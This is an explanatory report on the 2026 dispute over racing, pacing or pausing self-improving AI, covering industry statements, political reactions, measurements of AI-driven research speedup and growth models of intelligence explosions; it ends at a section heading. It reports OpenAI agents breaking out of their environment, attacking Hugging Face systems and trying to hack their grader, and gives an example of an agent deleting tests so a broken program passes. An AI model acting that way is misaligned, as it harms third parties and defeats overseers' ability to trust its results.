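# Whether to race toward self-improving AI, slow it down, or enhance humans first

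## How the dispute over the speed of AI development arose

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence are giving AI a growing share of that work. They disagree with one another, with governments and with outside critics about how fast this should happen. The idea behind the dispute dates from 1965, and the first large public campaign for a halt began in 2023. The dispute became an open quarrel in the summer and autumn of 2026, when chief executives began asking for limits on their own industry and the US president called the danger a hoax.

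### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The four mentioned most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A model begins as an enormous set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them automatically, first until the model predicts text well and then until it can carry out tasks such as writing software. The developer tests the result, sells access to it and starts on the next model. Many current models also work as agents, taking many steps on a computer to reach a goal instead of answering one question at a time.

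All of this uses compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI. With more compute, a developer can train bigger models, try more experiments and run more agents at once. The number of agents matters a good deal once agents are doing the research.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking, which is the difficult part. For example, a coding agent might get a broken program to pass its tests by deleting the tests. A developer who looks only at the score would see a perfect result and not notice that the program is still broken.

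Superintelligence would be AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. No such system exists yet. It would be more capable than "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI helping to build better AI, which in turn helps to build still better AI. Humans may do anything from most of the work to none of it. In full RSI, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without humans. An intelligence explosion is RSI in which each improvement comes faster than the last, so that capability rises very steeply. Writers often don't distinguish between these three terms, and this alone explains some apparent contradictions in the record.

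### Race, pace, or enhance humans first

People who want to race think developers should pursue self-improving AI quickly, both for its potential benefits and because a rival may otherwise get there first. People who want to slow it down would limit how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. People who want to enhance humans first think self-improving AI should wait while people raise their own cognitive ability through genetic, medical or brain-interface methods.

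A pause is narrower than any of these. It is a temporary halt to frontier capability development, with conditions for ending it. Several people who appear later in this history favor pacing but oppose a pause.

### From 1965 to the 2023 pause letter

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. No company could act on this idea for more than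 half a century, so the question of how fast to develop AI hardly came up.

The dispute arose in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. The leading labs did not pause, and that July Musk announced his own AI company.

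Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks the request was premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### Summer 2026: asking for the option to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay, "When AI Builds Itself", arguing that AI systems might soon be able to design and build their own successors with little human input. It based this partly on the fact that Claude, its AI model, was by then writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the *option* to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It suggested a global coordination mechanism, loosely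 modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed.

The call met with skepticism. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days earlier and did not answer questions about how such a brake would work. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told him that he did not think the call was genuine and that there was no chance of a slowdown. He gave Elon Musk, rather than China, as his main reason, saying that Musk "would never slow down."

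A month later, employees of different AI companies made the same request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement dated July 2026. By September, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies had signed it. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society might need to buy time, they wrote, but every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

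They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask the government to use those tools, and they did not say when anyone should.

The seniority of the signatories is the striking part. They include:

- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
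- Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer
- Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines
- Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence

Some added personal comments, which differ more than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody would leave unilaterally. Zhao thought frontier labs were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Sutskever agreed with the diagnosis but warned that the proposal would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

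Also in July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment the company was running them in and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei later said the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, and in August it said it would also slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

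### September 2026: the chief executives

The second week of September began with dissent from inside the labs. On the 6th, Pachocki wrote in a post called "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

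Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer the same Tuesday, Curi and colleagues reported: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the Senate, Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday the 12th, at ten in the morning in New York. In June his company had wanted the option of slowing down; now he wrote that developers "must slow the pace". He gave two reasons, the growing part of AI in building AI and the Hugging Face attack. Pacing, as he used the word, does not mean halting training. It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He proposed three steps:

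1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

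Amodei also wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. In June Anthropic had written "We are not there yet" about what sounds like the same thing. The statements differ mostly because the June essay used the term for something close to full RSI, while the September essay used it for the broader process, in which people still do much of the work.

Replies came quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right." Berkowitz presented this as a shock because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. His agreement was still a surprise and fit poorly with Giansiracusa's prediction, although agreeing with an essay doesn't amount to slowing a training run. Musk also had a commercial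 tie to Anthropic, which rents a lot of data center capacity from him.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed at half past twelve: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI too, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. On Sunday Altman went further, writing that pacing would have drawbacks but be worth it, and that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. He wanted the government's help with international coordination. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, was the most reserved of the four, writing that the essay pointed in the right direction and that "the details need working through".

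Some people doubted the executives' sincerity. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official who is still influential on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

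### The US president

Donald Trump had opposed AI regulation since returning to office in 2025, when he revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI oversight. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. His first response to the chief executives was fairly mild. On September 13 he warned against slowing AI down and complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, but he did not object to some guardrails (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026).

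The tone had changed by Monday, when Trump posted on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), also quoted him asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

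Trump repeated this position at the United Nations on September 22, in more formal language. That morning, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, but added that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. He also proposed renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. His administration has since adopted the phrase, which refers to all AI and is unrelated to the technical term "superintelligence".

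In November he sounded milder. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS program *60 Minutes*, and he was open to working on them with Democrats, provided that regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), saw some openness in this, though how much was unclear. He had said something similar on September 13, the day before the hoax posts.

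On November 19, Trump told other leaders at an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he went on to say the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" and would not allow it. He had softened his position on domestic safeguards since mid-September, but not on the international rules that Amodei, Altman and the signatories of the July letter had all asked Washington to help build. At the same meeting, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

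## How much of AI development AI now does

The philosopher Toby Ord counts any AI help in building better AI as recursive self-improvement (RSI). By that broad definition, RSI began some years ago, and the task is to measure how far it has gone.

### Degrees of self-improvement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay calling for an option to slow down, describes how AI's role in the company's own work has grown. Until 2023, people there wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets of code and pasting them into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running the code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last step, in which agents would build and train new models themselves, as "20XX?".

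Anthropic also publishes a chart that tracks its development work by numbered levels of automation. In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, pointed out that Level 5 was still at 0 percent. He found its definition a bit unclear but took it to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, which would fall short of an AI building its own successor.

Narayanan objected to other readers taking the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He distinguished six things: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a process, faster progress, RSI and an intelligence explosion. (He evidently means something close to full RSI, since he puts it near the end of the chain.) A researcher who asks an agent to debug a training run has delegated a task. If the agent can do it reliably without human intervention, it has automated the task. But building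 a model takes many such tasks, plus the decisions that connect them, and automating the tasks leaves those decisions to people.

Narayanan's precedent is ordinary software. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode and software engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship moderately faster, and Narayanan sees no clear improvement for users. He expects the same as Level 4 approaches 100 percent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

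### Code and working hours

Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from the low single digits before the company launched its Claude Code agent in February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. The 80 percent figure counts only production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

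The typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure only quantity. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

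Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies about research as a whole. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. Then even infinitely fast coding could only double their output, because the other work would take as long as before. Code output rose eightfold, so the amount of other work per piece of code can't be fixed.

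In an analysis that METR (2026) published in July, Kwa describes two possibilities that do fit. In one, code and other work are strong complements. Coding has become at least 23 times faster and takes up about a sixth of the working day instead of half, and researchers get 2.75 times as much done overall. In the other, code substitutes easily for other work, so researchers code nearly all day and produce 4.2 times as much per hour. Kwa concludes that the overall gain is plausibly more than twofold, which is well below eightfold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

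Surveys don't settle how much AI contributes either. In a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median participant said AI made them 3 times as fast, but participants said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

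The usual way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is a controlled trial in which they work sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. METR ran one, but in a February 2026 update it called the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part when it meant working without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speedup too low. METR also couldn't time the work properly when developers ran several agents at once.

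OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work that day. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people.

These hours don't measure what the agents got done. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds as many hours as one that finds a better training method. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher's use came to more than $600 a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth's came to more than $7,000.

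The same publication has better evidence on results. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI published an update in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

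### Experiments

Anthropic runs the same test each time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

The 4-fold figure is what a person achieves in a working day, and a person with more time might do much better. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The test does show that AI has rapidly become much better at optimizing for a fixed goal when it gets its score back quickly.

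A second experiment gave the agents more freedom. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for alignment because people may have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents, designing every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

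Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours. The agents put in roughly ten times that, though they worked in parallel. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the winning result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The transfer problem is the most serious of these caveats because a method that works only in the test setting is of limited use to anyone building a model.

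Anthropic's test of judgment is more ambiguous. From real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, the company picked out 129 moments when the researcher went off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

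In every one of these cases, Anthropic already knew that the human had chosen poorly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's move was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If these two sets are typical of weak and strong human moves, Claude would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of their moves were weak, and presumably they aren't. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still progress on the harder moments, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the people it works with.

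### METR's estimate of the overall speedup

All of this could be true without models improving any faster than before. METR investigated whether improvement had sped up, working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

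The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

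The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are counted. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

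Attributing the speedup to AI is harder than measuring it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If that is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

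Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore based on a published measurement with wide error bars, but its attribution to AI depends on the judgment of people who saw evidence they could not publish.

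The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

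Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

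That is far above Kwa's 2.75. Some of the difference may be real, since Kwa analyzed the second quarter and Cotra the autumn, when researchers had stronger models. But the squaring depends entirely on assuming that labor and compute matter equally. If labor mattered twice as much as compute, 2 to 3 times would become about 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9. The 10 is a rough inference from METR's estimate, so it is at least as uncertain as that estimate.

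### TasteVal and research judgment

Researchers use "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two skills in *TasteVal*, using eight AI research tasks they wrote from scratch. The model being tested proposes experiments but cannot write or run code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments and reports back, so that the results reflect the model's judgment rather than its programming skill.

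Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions as the models, with 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt was the baseline. The main measure is how quickly a model reaches a given score compared with the expert. A model that needs 10 hours of chip time where the expert needed 20 gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at an average cost of $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Models now reach good results much sooner, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, is not improving any faster and still doubles every 14.6 months.

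The tasks were easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favored the experts, who had known the scoring method. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them measured early how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

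Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 submissions from 18 models, and none in the human experts' submissions either.

### What people still do

TasteVal gives every participant the problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. Models do worse on the tests that come closest to that choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and about 77 percent for another human researcher.

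In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure taste by agreement with people, so they would give a lower score to a model whose taste was better than ours. Better taste seems unlikely to explain the 60 percent result, though.

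The companies' own accounts agree with this. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic says its people are "for now" better than AI at choosing worthwhile problems, judging whether to believe a result and knowing when to give up on an approach.

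The evidence for the delegation step in Narayanan's chain is overwhelming, and the evidence for automating well-specified tasks is strong. Nobody has shown an automated process that goes from one model to the next. Yet METR's estimate suggests that progress at Anthropic has probably sped up already, even though that step comes later in the chain. AI can apparently speed up the field while people still make the decisions, as long as it does enough of the work between them.

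Narayanan and Anthropic disagree about how much protection the work humans still do offers. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because the work between tasks is hard to formalize, and he thinks this bottleneck helps people keep control. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude already does well.

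## Whether self-improvement would run away

Much of the argument over speed depends on whether AI that has sped up research will keep speeding it up. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, a developer with a lead of a few months could soon be years ahead, and people would have little chance to learn from one model's faults before a far stronger model replaced it. If each improvement helps less than the one before, AI would still develop quickly, but at a pace people have some experience with.

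In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI gains when it uses its improved ability to improve itself further.

### The feedback model

Toby Ord sets out the standard way to calculate this in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do with it, and suppose that AI does all the research. A company's research workforce is then its compute multiplied by A, so doubling A gives it twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. How fast that workforce improves A depends on two numbers from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

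- λ is the return to research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder ideas become to find. At β = 1, once A has doubled, the same workforce improves it at only half the percentage rate.

With compute fixed, A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β exceeds 1, and falls if r is below 1. (Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β.) In the long run, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r exceeds 1, doubling the AI workforce improves software enough to more than double the workforce again.

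If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next three take about 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take 35 months. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, even infinitely many doublings would take a finite total of 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months.

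If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The doublings take 6 months, then 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1, and the thousandfold improvement takes ten years. The percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A still rises without limit, roughly as the fifth power of time.

The value of r doesn't determine how quickly this happens. A λ of 1.2 is generous, since Jones's model doesn't allow it to exceed 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the series ends after about 90 months instead of 46.

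Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. The equation has to stop fitting before then, and the practical question is how much A will have grown when it does.

### The work AI doesn't do

The model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do some of it, the gain is limited by Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 90 percent of the work tenfold. The AI's part now takes 9 hours, but the human part still takes 10, so the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster again, the overall speedup rises to 9.2, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10. Raising the AI's share of the work to 99 percent, at the original tenfold speed, would also give a speedup of 9.2.

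The tasks left to humans limit the feedback loop as well as the project's speed. When AI does 90 percent of the work ten times as fast as humans, making it another 1 percent faster speeds up the whole project by only about half a percent. When it works a hundred times as fast, the same improvement adds less than a tenth of a percent. So the loop gets weaker as AI improves at the tasks it already does, then much stronger if it takes over the last human ones. It is therefore risky to judge a fully automated loop by a partly automated one.

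### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If software efficiency doubles while the number of chips stays the same, a company has twice as many AI researchers sharing the same hardware for experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experimenting. Suppose labor and experimental compute matter equally, as in Ajeya Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, and only labor grows. Then research effort rises with the square root of A, which halves the effective λ. In the explosive case above, λ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and r falls to 0.6, so each doubling takes a third longer than the last.

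Two things work against this. Better algorithms often reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Companies are also adding chips very quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every 10 months. But so far that growth has come from investors' money and construction crews, and better software alone won't speed it up.

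In the model from the course notes *CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, the amount of new compute added depends on intelligence raised to a power c. If c is below 1, compute lags behind and self-improvement fizzles. If c is exactly 1, compute and intelligence both grow exponentially, and if it is above 1, they explode. The model has no term for ideas getting harder to find (a positive β), so it makes an explosion look easier than it would be if they did.

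### Data

Training AI models requires data as well as chips. In mathematics and coding, AI can produce its own data by generating many problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a dispute over how far this method extends.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI researchers would soon find a much more efficient learning algorithm. We know one is possible because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. A system with such an algorithm might need only a little human data to check that its skills carry over to new fields.

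Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because running a large research program takes knowledge that nobody has written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI models, already runs short of human experts to design them. He says going too fast will "just produce slop".

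The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among the skeptics in July, when Transformer quoted him as expecting models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every skill. By November he expected superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a comparison of public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better architectures did. This supports Reed less than it might seem to, because the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

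The finding covers only pre-training on public datasets, so it provides little evidence about the practice environments McIntyre builds, where the shortage of experts is worst.

### Ord and the length of a generation

The feedback model treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Developers have to design, train and test each AI system before it can help develop the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

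If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gains become. In a continuous model where A grows at a rate proportional to its square, A reaches infinity in finite time. But if the same rule applies once per generation, with generations of equal length, A grows doubly exponentially, which is extremely fast but always finite.

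Reaching that wall would require generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would fit, since they add up to 2 years, but the sum of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and adding the same small amount to A in every generation would be enough.

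In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which doubling times shrink quickly. Suppose that AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling in speed takes 2 years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year and the one after that takes 6 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 years.

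Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those gains will probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up while generation times fall, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they stop falling, and finally level off near some ceiling.

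In the example with λ = 1.2, such limits keep A from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still grows very fast. Suppose no generation can take less than a month and each can at most double A. The first 13 doublings still take 39 months. After that, A doubles every month, a 4,000-fold improvement each year. Ord similarly notes that even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

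He also concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out, because whether growth runs away depends on the whole course of the process. If a capability measure grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, this would look like the beginning of a runaway, but it would also fit growth that keeps speeding up without becoming infinite in a finite time.

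### Ramez Naam's case, and the replies

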